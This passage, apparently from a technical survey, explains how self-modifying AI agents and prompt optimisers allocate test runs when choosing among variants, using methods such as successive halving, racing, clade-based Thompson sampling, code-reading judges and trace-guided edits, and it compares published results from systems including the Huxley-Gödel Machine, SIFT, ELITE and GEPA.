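| PACE | up to 50 | 4% | 36% | 55 days | +0.3 points |
| One-sided paired test at the 5% level | 490 | 80% | 5% | 26 days | +0.8 points |
| Greedy screen, then the paired test on new runs | 50, then 490 if it passes | 59% | 2% | 16 days | +1.3 points |

Greedy acceptance has by far the shortest effective generation time, but it adopts nearly four harmful edits for every good one. Most of its real improvements only repair earlier damage, and changes that lift the agent above its previous best soon become very rare.

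PACE makes the opposite error, missing 96% of the good edits on 50 tasks. It adopts so few good edits that its rare mistakes make up a third of its adoptions. Adding tasks would help less than expected, because a loss in PACE cancels about 1.7 wins and a variant with this 5-point gain wins only 1.67 times for each loss, so the stake tends to stay about the same. Betting a quarter of the stake instead of half would work better for a gain this size, but the variant would still typically need about 470 pairs of runs to be adopted.

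These results depend on good edits being rare. In the earlier example of a single lineage, where about a third of edits helped, greedy acceptance with 40 pairs of runs worked best.

The share of variants that an acceptance test rejects does not show whether the test is too strict. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), agents proposed 2,306 rules for themselves, and the system discarded 1,062 of them after testing. Only further tests of the discarded rules, like the tests Cai and colleagues ran, could show how many would have helped.

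The two-stage rule does best in the table because it runs the long test only on variants that have passed a short one. The second stage needs new runs because the scores from the first are subject to the winner's curse. The system in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) first screens candidates on tasks related to the proposed change. It then runs the chosen one repeatedly on the full development set and adopts it only if its pass rate is higher than the baseline's. Even in the two-stage example, confirming the variants that pass the screen takes more than three-quarters of the total time, and most of those variants are harmful.

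## Dividing a limited number of task runs among many variants

The two-stage rule saves task runs by giving the long test only to variants that pass a short one. A search can use each run to try a new variant, learn more about one that has done well, or recheck one that has done badly, possibly by chance. Dividing the runs equally is simple, but it uses as many on the worst variant as on the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests avoid some of this waste, and some later systems reach similar scores with about half the runs that full testing needs.

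### Dropping the weaker half

Statisticians model this problem as a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a player with a limited number of pulls. Each variant is a machine with its own unknown payout rate, each task run is a pull, and each pass is a payout. In the version called best-arm identification, the player only has to name the best machine at the end, and the payouts along the way don't count.

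Successive halving is a simple method for this. It splits the budget into equal rounds, shares each round's runs equally among the remaining variants, and drops the half with the lower scores. With 16 variants and 320 runs, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Variants left | New runs for each | Runs in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 |

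An equal division would give every variant 20 runs. Successive halving gives the two finalists 75 each and the first eight variants eliminated only five each.

Suppose the true pass rates vary by 5 points around 40%, as in earlier examples. With an equal division of runs, the top scorer is about 3.7 points better than the average variant. With successive halving, the winner is about 4.5 points better, even if each round ignores the results of earlier rounds. An equal division would need roughly 540 runs to match that. If writing and testing variants take as long as they do in SIFT, and runs happen one at a time, successive halving shortens the generation from about 30 hours to 19, three of which are spent writing the 16 variants.

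The method can drop a good variant early. A variant with a true pass rate of 50%, far better than most of the others, has about a one-in-three chance of being dropped after the first five runs.

Successive halving doesn't always save clock time either. With 320 machines, an equal division takes as long as the slowest task, while successive halving waits for the slowest task in each of its four rounds. Dropping weak variants leaves more runs for comparing the two finalists, but it doesn't reduce the number that comparison needs. If the finalists differ by 5 points, the search still needs about 620 pairs of runs to tell them apart reliably.

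### Choosing prompts with a few hundred calls

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to prompts in a system called TRIPLE. Earlier prompt optimisers either tested every prompt equally or used a bandit rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which tries to maximise the total score across all tests. UCB therefore keeps retesting a prompt that scores well, although testing its closest rivals would help more in identifying the best prompt.

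In the main experiment, a language model wrote 30 prompts for each task, and TRIPLE had 150 calls to choose one, an average of five per prompt. With GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks, successive halving chose prompts that scored on average 15% higher than those chosen by dividing the calls equally, and 5% higher than those chosen by UCB. A related method that can drop a prompt after any call gained 12% over equal division and 3% over UCB. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 46% counts as 15%.

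The advantage of careful allocation shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt, all the methods chose about equally good prompts.

TRIPLE can also choose among more prompts than it has calls. Given 150 prompts and 100 calls, it grouped similar prompts, looked for the best group and then searched within it. On GPT-3.5 this beat two earlier methods by 21% and 38%. Grouping works because similar prompts tend to perform alike, so running one prompt gives some information about others like it.

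All of this assumes that someone has already decided how many runs the task deserves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, describe BudgetAPO, which sets the size of the test from the task's own noise. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 questions and measures σ, the standard deviation of the scores. It then chooses a test of

s = (σ/0.10)²

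questions, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This size gives each prompt's score a standard error of about 10 points. BudgetAPO uses the same s questions for the rest of the search, so it always compares a new prompt with the current one on the same questions.

Adding questions to the test leaves fewer calls for trying new prompts. With a cap of 250 calls and two new prompts per round, a 10-question test allows 11 rounds, while a 25-question test allows only four.

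Liu and colleagues compared BudgetAPO with five other optimisers on seven benchmarks and five models, with three searches for each combination. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% with 250 calls, compared with 61.5% for the best of the others and 59.0% for the starting prompt. GEPA, the optimiser that has a model reflect on failures, returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its searches. Its first validation pass can take 300 calls, so it often ran out of calls before choosing a better prompt. On one model, GEPA needed 500 calls to match the score that BudgetAPO reached with 100, but this difference reflects GEPA's unsuitability for tiny budgets as much as the quality of BudgetAPO's rule.

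In a comparison on one model, setting the test size according to the noise scored 1.8 points higher than always using 20 questions. About two-thirds of that gain came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. All three HotpotQA searches used the smallest test, which the rule selects when measured noise is low. The gain there is therefore weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that the rule helps most on noisy tasks, and more likely came from having 11 rounds of new prompts instead of five.

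The noise measure can also be too low. If answers simply pass or fail, σ depends only on the starting prompt's pass rate, and it is small when that prompt fails nearly every question. BudgetAPO would then choose a small test, even though better prompts might pass about half the questions, the rate at which noise is greatest.

A standard error of 10 points is far too large to confirm any single improvement. In the final test, 13% of the new prompts BudgetAPO returned scored more than a point below the starting prompt. The 250 calls don't include calls to the model that writes the prompts, which can make up a larger share of the cost when tests are this short.

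To save runs, GEPA gives a new prompt the full validation test only if it beats its parent prompt on a few examples. A model writes the new prompt after studying the parent's results on those same examples.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, checked how well a three-example test screens prompts before full validation. Of the 458 prompts that passed, only 233 (51%) beat their parents in full validation, while 54 tied and 171 did worse. Gains on the three examples were almost unrelated to gains in full validation, with a correlation of 0.08. The model had just studied those examples, so a prompt may pass by fixing them and little else.

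The gate may still be worth using, because testing a prompt on three examples takes very few task runs. Most of the later rewrites that Hu and Tang checked did not help, so 51% could be a real improvement, although the tasks and models differ. Nobody fully tested the prompts that failed the gate, so we don't know how many good ones it rejected.

AdaGEPA keeps the gate, but before that step it may replace one of the three examples with another that targets a known weakness of the parent. In the largest comparison, ten pairs of searches on a dialogue benchmark, AdaGEPA was 1.6 points ahead of GEPA halfway through the budget, but the lead was gone by the end. Better examples seem to produce some improvements sooner, which shortens the effective generation time early in a search.

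### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A self-modifying agent has no fixed pool of variants to choose from, so it also has to decide when to write another one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the agent that Robeyns and colleagues built always write a variant, then immediately test it on a set of tasks. Even if a new variant fails nine tasks in a row, it keeps using runs that could go to an older, more promising one.

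Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, separate the two activities. At each step, their system either writes one variant or runs one existing variant on one task. It makes up to three decisions:

- whether to write or test,
- which parent to change, if it writes,
- which variant to run, if it tests.

To choose a parent, the system adds up the passes and failures of a variant and all its descendants, then calculates a single pass rate. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the system's name refers to Julian Huxley, whose idea of clades inspired it.

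Suppose variant A passed 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants passed 10 of 40, so its family rate is 16/50, or 32%. Variant B passed 4 of 10, but its descendants passed 24 of 40, so its family rate is 28/50, or 56%. A search based on individual scores would choose A as the next parent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B.

It says "usually" because the system leaves some of the choice to chance, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each variant, it draws a random number from the range of pass rates that the results so far make plausible, and it picks the variant with the highest draw. With s passes and f failures, the draw comes from the distribution

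Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)).

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1. At that point, the draws for B's family, with 28 passes in 50 runs, centre on 56% with a standard deviation of 7 points. For a family with only 2 passes in 4 runs, they centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 19 points, so this family has the higher draw nearly four times in ten. The search therefore gives further runs to families that have had few, but rarely to those with many failures. As the budget is spent, τ grows, the draws vary less, and the search concentrates on the leading families.

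The system uses the same method to choose which variant to test, but counts only each variant's own results. Good variants therefore receive more runs. Since those runs count towards the family total, the family's pass rate moves closer to that of its best members.

After N task runs, the system writes a new variant if N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of variants it already has, and otherwise tests an existing one. After 100 runs there are about 16 variants, with an average of 6 runs each. After 800 there are about 55, with 15 runs each, and after 8,000 about 220, with 36 each. Testing per variant therefore increases as the search goes on, which makes sense if useful edits become rarer.

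At the end, the system guards against lucky scores by comparing variants on a low percentile of the plausible range for each one's true pass rate. A variant that passed both of its runs could easily have a true pass rate of 25%, while one that passed 45 of 60 almost certainly has a true pass rate above 50%. The system would choose the second, although its measured score is lower.

Writing and testing variants can also happen at the same time. As soon as a processor finishes one job, it starts another, using the latest results and allowing for the jobs still in progress, so no processor waits for the slowest task in a batch.

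Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 task runs each.

| Search | Pass rate on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Processor hours | Pass rate on Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
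| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as many processor hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot. But both did the same number of task runs, and the hours measure how long processors were reserved for the search, so much of the saving probably came from less waiting. The cost of model calls may not have fallen by nearly as much.

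The accuracy gain is less certain. On the SWE-bench tasks, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks out of 60, which is within the usual variation between individual searches that Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench.

A longer search, with 8,000 runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the pass rate by 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent passed 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. Most of the gain was therefore real, though some of it may have come from luck or from fitting the particular tasks.

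### Good scorers and good parents

The case for pooling is that variants that score well on tasks don't always produce good descendants, which Wang and colleagues call the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. They looked back over completed searches and compared each variant's score with the best pass rate among its descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the scores the Darwin Gödel Machine uses, 0.44 for those Robeyns and colleagues use, and 0.78 for the family pass rate. To make the comparison fair, they excluded the variant's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the family rate.

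These correlations give more weight to variants with more runs. Without the weights, the family rate's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the individual scores. On Polyglot, the family rate's correlation is clearly higher than theirs with or without the weights. The advantage on SWE-bench therefore comes mainly from families with many runs, and pooling is little help in judging a new variant.

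A weak correlation also doesn't prove that variants that code well produce weak descendants. A score from a few dozen runs is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the true qualities match closely. Pooling may help simply because it uses more runs. Each system's correlation also comes from its own search, so the three correlations describe different sets of variants. A fairer test would score the same variants many more times and compare their true pass rates with the success of their descendants.

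Wang and colleagues also connect their method to Schmidhuber's original design, the Gödel machine. They define a variant's potential as the expected quality of the best agent that its family will eventually produce, and prove that a search with the exact value of this potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only writing variants, not testing them, uses up the budget. For today's agents, testing uses nearly all of it.

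### Easy tasks and informative ones

Pass rates are hard to compare between variants that have attempted different tasks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* therefore objects to scoring variants on random samples of tasks, which favours variants that happen to draw easy ones.

Testing every variant on the same tasks can make comparisons much less noisy. On Terminal-Bench, about two-thirds of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. If each variant attempts its own ten random tasks and passes 40% on average, chance moves its score by about 15 points. If all variants attempt the same ten tasks, and the same ones are hard for all of them, the chance variation specific to each variant is only about 9 points.

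*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of testing scaffolds on the same tasks. The researchers recorded 24 searches in which every scaffold attempted all 300 available tasks, then worked out what the scores would have been if all scaffolds after the first ten had attempted only 60. The table shows how often each choice of tasks put two scaffolds in the right order when their full scores were within 3 points, where guessing would be right half the time.

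| The 60 tasks for each scaffold | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The same informative tasks for all | 73% |
| A different sample of informative tasks for each | 67% |
| The same random tasks for all | 65% |
| Different random tasks for each | 63% |

A task is informative if some scaffolds pass it and others fail. A task that every scaffold passes uses up a run without showing which scaffold is better.

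Testing variants on the same tasks helped, as the objection predicts, but choosing informative tasks helped more. The difference between shared and separate random tasks was small partly because Luo and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusts for each task's difficulty. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses raw pass rates, which don't include this adjustment.

The EvalAlloc method starts by running the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks. It uses the results to pick 54 informative tasks that every later scaffold attempts, along with six others that can change from one scaffold to the next. A statistical model then estimates how each later scaffold would have done on the remaining 240. This estimate is necessary because the informative tasks are not of average difficulty, so a raw score on them can't be compared with a score on all 300.

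Once the search ends, EvalAlloc applies successive halving to all the scaffolds it has made. It keeps the best 30 after the first round, then 15, then 8, and runs those 8 on every task before choosing one. Scaffolds skip tasks they have already attempted.

Luo and colleagues tried this with two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of reading, fact-checking and instruction-following tasks. They ran three searches per setting, and each search made about 80 scaffolds. In the next table, scores are averages on new tasks, and runs are a percentage of the number needed to test about 80 scaffolds on all 300 tasks.

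| Testing method | ShinkaEvolve score | Runs | AdaEvolve score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, keep the last scaffold | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| No tests until the end, then successive halving | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| A random half of the tasks | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| All tasks | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

EvalAlloc matched full testing with about half the runs. Its lead of just over a point is too small to trust, because repeated searches on one of the benchmarks varied by 8 or 9 points. (ShinkaEvolve's full testing used less than 100% because broken scaffolds cost nothing to test.)

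Perhaps the most surprising result is in the second row, where a ShinkaEvolve search that got no feedback while writing scaffolds came within 2 points of full testing, as long as the final selection was careful. AdaEvolve lost 7 points without feedback. How much testing a search needs along the way evidently depends on how it uses the results. A self-modifying agent may need more feedback than either, because each variant also writes the next.

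EvalAlloc reduces runs more than it reduces tokens. With ShinkaEvolve, it needed 52% of the runs but 65% of the tokens, because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per task and EvalAlloc runs them more often. It also needs many runs up front. Testing ten scaffolds on 300 tasks takes 3,000 runs, nearly four times the whole budget in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's shorter searches. The method suits cheap tasks and long searches better than coding agents that cost several dollars a run.

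### Letting the results decide when to stop

Successive halving drops half the variants in every round, even if the results don't yet show which ones are worse. Racing, a more flexible method, runs the remaining variants on one task at a time and drops a variant only when a statistical test shows that it is worse than the others.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *AdaEva* on searches for optimisation programs, such as rules for packing items into bins or scheduling jobs on machines. These programs are not agents, but the search has the same form. A language model writes the programs, and each has to solve many example problems before its average score is reliable. The comparison covered 14 combinations of search system, problem type and language model, and within each combination every method had the same total number of example problems. The alternatives tested every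 program on one example, or on a quarter, half or all of the examples.

On new problems, racing had the best average rank in 8 of the 14 combinations, while testing on all the examples was worst or second worst in 11. No fixed number of examples worked well everywhere. A single example was the best choice for one version of the bin-packing search and the worst for several others.

The number of examples needed to compare programs depends on how much the programs' ranking varies from one example to another. For bin packing, a sample of programs ranked in the same order on every example, and racing needed only 7 examples per program on average. For scheduling, where the order varied more, it needed 19. A test with the same fixed number of examples for both problems would be too long for bin packing or too short for scheduling.

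Racing would probably save fewer runs on agents. Their results vary so much between runs that two similar variants could both remain under test for hundreds of runs. Most of the savings would come from dropping clearly worse variants.

Early stopping also means writing more variants. With the same evaluation budget, Nguyen and colleagues' methods examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many programs as full testing did, but this comparison leaves out the resources used to write them. By SIFT's figures, if each variant gets only five runs, writing it takes about a sixth of the money and two-fifths of the processor time spent on it, and no method of dividing up tests can reduce that part.

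A search could also decide whether a variant is worth testing before running it. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this decision to a language model, which reads each proposed change and the scores of the variant's relatives, then chooses a full test, a short test or none. The model follows a written strategy and revises it as results come in. In one search, the strategy was at first to test almost everything, and by the end to reserve full tests for major redesigns that did well on the short test.

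The researchers added EvoAlloc to ShinkaEvolve and ran five searches on each of two problems. The first was to find scaffolds for the 2024 school mathematics competition that Gideoni and colleagues used. A full test meant running all 30 questions three times, and a short test meant running eight of them once. Ordinary ShinkaEvolve needed 69 full tests to reach an average score of 35.3%. EvoAlloc reached it with 28 (59% fewer) and used 61% fewer tokens. On the second problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, EvoAlloc needed 26 full tests instead of 148 (82% fewer).

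A group that stops at a target score would keep these savings. When the searches continued to the full budget of 75 tests on the mathematics problem, EvoAlloc used 31% more tokens than ShinkaEvolve because it wrote many more scaffolds and ran many short tests. It averaged 39.6%, compared with 35.3% for ShinkaEvolve, but its five searches varied so much that chance could explain the gap. Both scores are probably too high, because they come from the same 30 questions that guided the search.

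A model that rejects variants without a full test can also reject good ones, and these mistakes normally go undetected. To find them, EvoAlloc gives a full test to a random 30% of the variants it has rejected. On the mathematics problem, it tested 132 rejected scaffolds this way across the five searches. A quarter of them scored higher than their parents, and six set a new best score for their search. If the other rejected scaffolds were similar, the searches discarded about 15 more that would have set a new best score.

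## Replacing task runs with cheaper judgements and better-aimed edits

EvoAlloc saves task runs by having a model read each change before deciding how much to test it. Two other systems from 2026 rely on reading even more. In SIFT, a model's assessment of the code guides the search while the tests are still running. ELITE runs no tasks during its search, yet it raised an agent's pass rate almost as much as searches that used 800 task runs. If such results hold widely, testing does not have to be the bottleneck.

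### A judge that compares code

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes SIFT, the system whose costs supplied many of the examples so far. Each new variant must first pass a four-task check. A language model judge then reads the variant's full code beside that of an existing variant and picks the one it considers more likely to perform well. The judge repeats this comparison with up to ten of the strongest existing variants, without ever seeing the benchmark's tasks or any scores.

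A win over a strong variant should count for more than a win over a weak one. SIFT therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each variant i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the judge prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ).

A variant with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The computer looks for the strengths that best explain all the wins and losses so far. It also adds a few imaginary wins and losses to every pair, since otherwise a new variant with three wins and no losses could get an infinite strength.

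SIFT then ranks the variants by strength and, separately, by measured pass rate. If a variant's places in the two rankings are a and b, counting the best as 0, and it has already been a parent v times, its weight in the draw for the next parent is

w = e^(−(a + b))/(1 + v).

Falling one place in either ranking cuts the weight by nearly two-thirds. SIFT gives an untested variant its parent's pass rate, so the variant can have offspring before its own results arrive. SIFT also uses the two rankings to choose which variant to test next.

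The table shows the results on all 225 Polyglot exercises. The starting agent passed 20.0% with Qwen3-30B and 14.2% with o3-mini.

| Search | Model that runs the tests | Pass rate | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Qwen3-30B | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3-30B | 30.5% | 347 |
| SIFT | Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 224 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | 30.7% | – |
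| SIFT | o3-mini | 35.1% | 59 |

For the o3-mini search, the paper's table gives 59 processor hours and a cost of $87, but its text gives 42 hours and $150. Three repeats of the o3-mini search ended with scores between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. But the two systems used different models to write the edits, so the search method may not explain the whole lead.

The judge's own contribution is harder to isolate. One o3-mini search reached 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% when GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the edits, was the judge, a difference of only four exercises. The 35.1% came with GPT-5.4 as judge, a stronger model than either the one writing the edits or the one running the tests. Most of the time saved came from writing and testing variants in parallel, which needs no judge. SIFT uses the judge mainly to choose parents and order the tests, and leaves to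 future work the use of a judge to rule out variants.

Still, the judge's rankings are informative. Across 50 variants from a Qwen search, the judge's strengths had a correlation of 0.45 with measured pass rates and a rank correlation of 0.68. The rank correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge saw a list of changes instead of the full code.

A test needs about 24 task runs to reach a correlation of 0.45 with true pass rates, if those rates vary by 5 points around 40% as in earlier examples. Those runs take over an hour one after another, while a judge can make ten comparisons in two and a half minutes. By the breeder's equation, replacing the three-run test with a judge that has this correlation would raise the gain from 0.40 to 1.5 points an hour. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.12 would match the three-run test's hourly gain.

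That calculation may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the 50 variants probably differed by more than 5 points, and a badly damaged variant is easier to spot than a slightly worse one. But noise in the measured pass rates makes the judge look less accurate than it is.

A judge can also keep a search from selecting a variant that scored well by luck. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring variant passed 19 of the 50 search tasks, and the judge's pick passed 18. The researchers then ran both three times on all 89 tasks. The top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's pick averaged 36.7%. From the code, the judge had identified that the top scorer's main addition, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default. It had also flagged the variant's new command tool as likely to cause trouble.

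On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the researchers retested the two variants that ranked highest with the judge and the two that ranked highest without one. Excluding scores from the search, the first pair averaged 51% and the second 47%. Each comparison covers only one search with a judge and one without, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Improving an agent without task runs

ELITE ("Explore-then-Integrate"), which Ren and colleagues compared with their reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine, tries to combine the useful parts of several variants instead of identifying the best one.

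In each generation, a model reads the agent's source code and a short history of its earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements. For each one, it identifies a weakness in the code and a mechanism to fix it. The agent makes each edit separately to the same parent. Ordinary scripts then check that each variant compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.

Next, the model reads summaries of the variants that passed and picks one to three whose changes seem useful and compatible. It then reads those changes in full and rewrites them as a single edit to the original parent. If the result passes stricter checks, including a short trial of how the agent calls its tools, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the original parent stays.

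Combining variants can be better than choosing one. In one generation, the agent's command tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it froze when a command printed too much text. One variant fixed the first fault and another fixed the second. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code, which neither variant could do alone.

Ren and colleagues ran three searches with each method, all starting from the same agent and using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The hours and costs of the two tested searches come from their first runs.

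| Search | Task runs | Clock time | Cost | Pass rate on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 hours | $45 | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 hours | $30 | 88.3% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 hours | $8 | 85.6% |

ELITE finished within two tasks of both tested searches, which had an advantage because they had also used the same 60 tasks for selection. ELITE did better on two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the pass rate from 33.3% to 45.6%, while the tested searches reached 50.0% and 48.3%.

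The clock times depend partly on how the researchers set up each search. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one edit at a time, while ELITE wrote up to seven at once. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had 20 parallel workers, so its time is the fairer comparison, and ELITE was still three times as fast. ELITE also cost just over a quarter as much, which parallel work can't explain. But the researchers did not match the budgets. ELITE stopped after ten generations, and the other two stopped after about 800 task runs.

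ELITE's effective generation time depends on which of its updates were real improvements. After one search had ended, Ren and colleagues ran its accepted versions on the 60 tasks. Five of the ten generations had produced an accepted update, and two of those five updates lowered the score. If this search took the average 4.9 hours, the agent adopted an update every 59 minutes and improved every 98 minutes.

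The figure of 98 minutes may be too low. The first accepted update raised the pass rate from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added 5 points, or three tasks. If two versions get different results on a fifth of the 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their pass rates is nearly 6 points. Perhaps only the first update was a real improvement. If so, the effective generation time was about five hours.

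The first improvement was also easy to find. Six of the seven separate variants in that generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Choosing any of those six would have added at least 16 points. Ren and colleagues also tried making a single edit per generation and keeping it whenever it passed the checks. This search reached 81.7% without choosing between variants.

Much of this is due to the starting agent, which, like the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent, could change a file only by overwriting the whole file. Programmers solved that problem for coding agents years ago, and their solutions are probably in a 2026 model's training data. In that sense, other people had already tested the edits on other agents.

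A better starting agent is harder to improve. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE once on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. Over six accepted updates, the number of SWE-bench Pro tasks passed rose from 43 to 50 out of 60. Across all three benchmarks, the total rose from 114 to 128 out of 160. This gain of nearly 9 percentage points is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The agent improved without task runs, though far less than the weak one had.

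ELITE needs its structural checks. When the researchers removed them, the final agents averaged 59.4%, slightly worse than the starting agent. In the search they examined in detail, the checks on the seven separate edits did little. They rejected seven of 48 variants, six of them by mistake. The stricter checks on the combined version mattered more, rejecting two of seven, one for putting tool calls in the wrong order and the other for making too many calls. These checks are also tests, but they need no benchmark tasks and give the same result every time, so each has to run only once.

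Testing might still have produced a better agent. In another single search, Ren and colleagues ran all seven variants in each generation on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the top scorer. This took 210 task runs per generation, and the search reached 91.7%, about 6 points above ELITE's average. When a model instead chose one of the seven by reading the code, the search reached 83.3%.

### Aimed edits and random mutations

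Biological mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. Useful ones are rare and have to be found through selection. A language model bases its edits on the scaffold's text and often on records of the scaffold's failures, so its edits should be better than random ones even before selection.

In the breeder's equation this raises m, the average effect of an edit. An agent that writes an edit every 11 minutes and adopts each one untested gains 5.5 × m points an hour. The best tested search in the earlier example gained 0.40 points an hour with m at zero. A higher m helps the tested search too, but even allowing for that, adopting every edit is faster once m exceeds 0.08 points. If m is −1, however, the agent that adopts every edit loses 5.5 points an hour.

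Whether an agent needs to test its edits therefore depends mostly on whether the average edit helps or harms. This can change during a search, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. An agent might do well without tests for a few generations and then start getting worse, with no test results to show the decline.

Records of failed runs seem to help a model aim its edits, since they can show where a scaffold failed and a score cannot. In an experiment reported in *Meta-Harness* (2026), a model designed scaffolds for classifying texts. When it could see only the earlier scaffolds and their scores, its median scaffold was 34.6% accurate. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%, while access to the full records raised it to 50.0%.

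The prompt optimiser GEPA relies on the same idea. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and gives a second model the full transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025). The second model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.

In one case, the original prompt for the second search in a question-answering system named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version told the model to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region. Random rewording would be unlikely to produce that advice.

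Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's parameters using only the scores. On six benchmarks with the Qwen3 8B model, GRPO used 24,000 task runs per benchmark and raised the average score from 45.2% to 48.9%. GEPA reached 54.9% with about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark. On one benchmark it found its best prompt after 678 runs, 35 times fewer than GRPO. GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%.

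GEPA used most of its runs to score finished prompts and choose between them. Because its edits were better aimed, it needed to learn from only 79 to 737 runs, which supplied the transcripts that led to its best prompts. On one benchmark, it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from six runs.

GEPA also uses the scores to choose parents. It keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, because a prompt that solves one unusual task may contain a lesson that a prompt that is better overall lacks. It then drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and draws parents in proportion to the number of tasks on which they lead. On four benchmarks, this method gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always changing the prompt with the best average.

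If edits are aimed, the editor should be able to predict their effects. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a system that records such predictions. In every round it runs the agent twice on each of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks, and a model turns the records into reports on what went wrong. A second model edits the scaffold and notes, for each edit, the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it may break. The system checks these predictions against the next round's results and reverts edits that didn't work.

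One set of 178 runs can therefore check several edits at once, and it also provides the failure records for the next edits. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Some of that gain may be luck, because 77.0% was the best of the ten rounds. But the final scaffold also brought gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points in all five other set-ups that Lin and colleagues tried, which used three other models and two other reasoning settings of GPT-5.4.

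The editor's predictions were only partly right. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, about five times the 6.5% that Lin and colleagues give for random guesses. Of the tasks it expected to break, 11.8% got worse, about twice the 5.6% for random guesses, and it missed nearly nine in ten of the tasks that got worse. Lin and colleagues conclude that the editor can explain why an edit should help but can't foresee what the edit will break.

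The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The random guesses seem to cover all 89 tasks, but only a task that sometimes fails can improve. If about 30% of tasks had a failure to fix, guessing among those would be right about 22% of the time, so the editor was perhaps one and a half times as good as chance at predicting improvements. By the same reasoning, it was about as much better than chance at predicting damage. Random variation between rounds also makes any set of predictions look worse.

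Similar systems require the same kind of forecast. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), for example, the editor has to name the tasks that an edit may break as well as those it should fix. This distinguishes predicted damage from unexpected damage.

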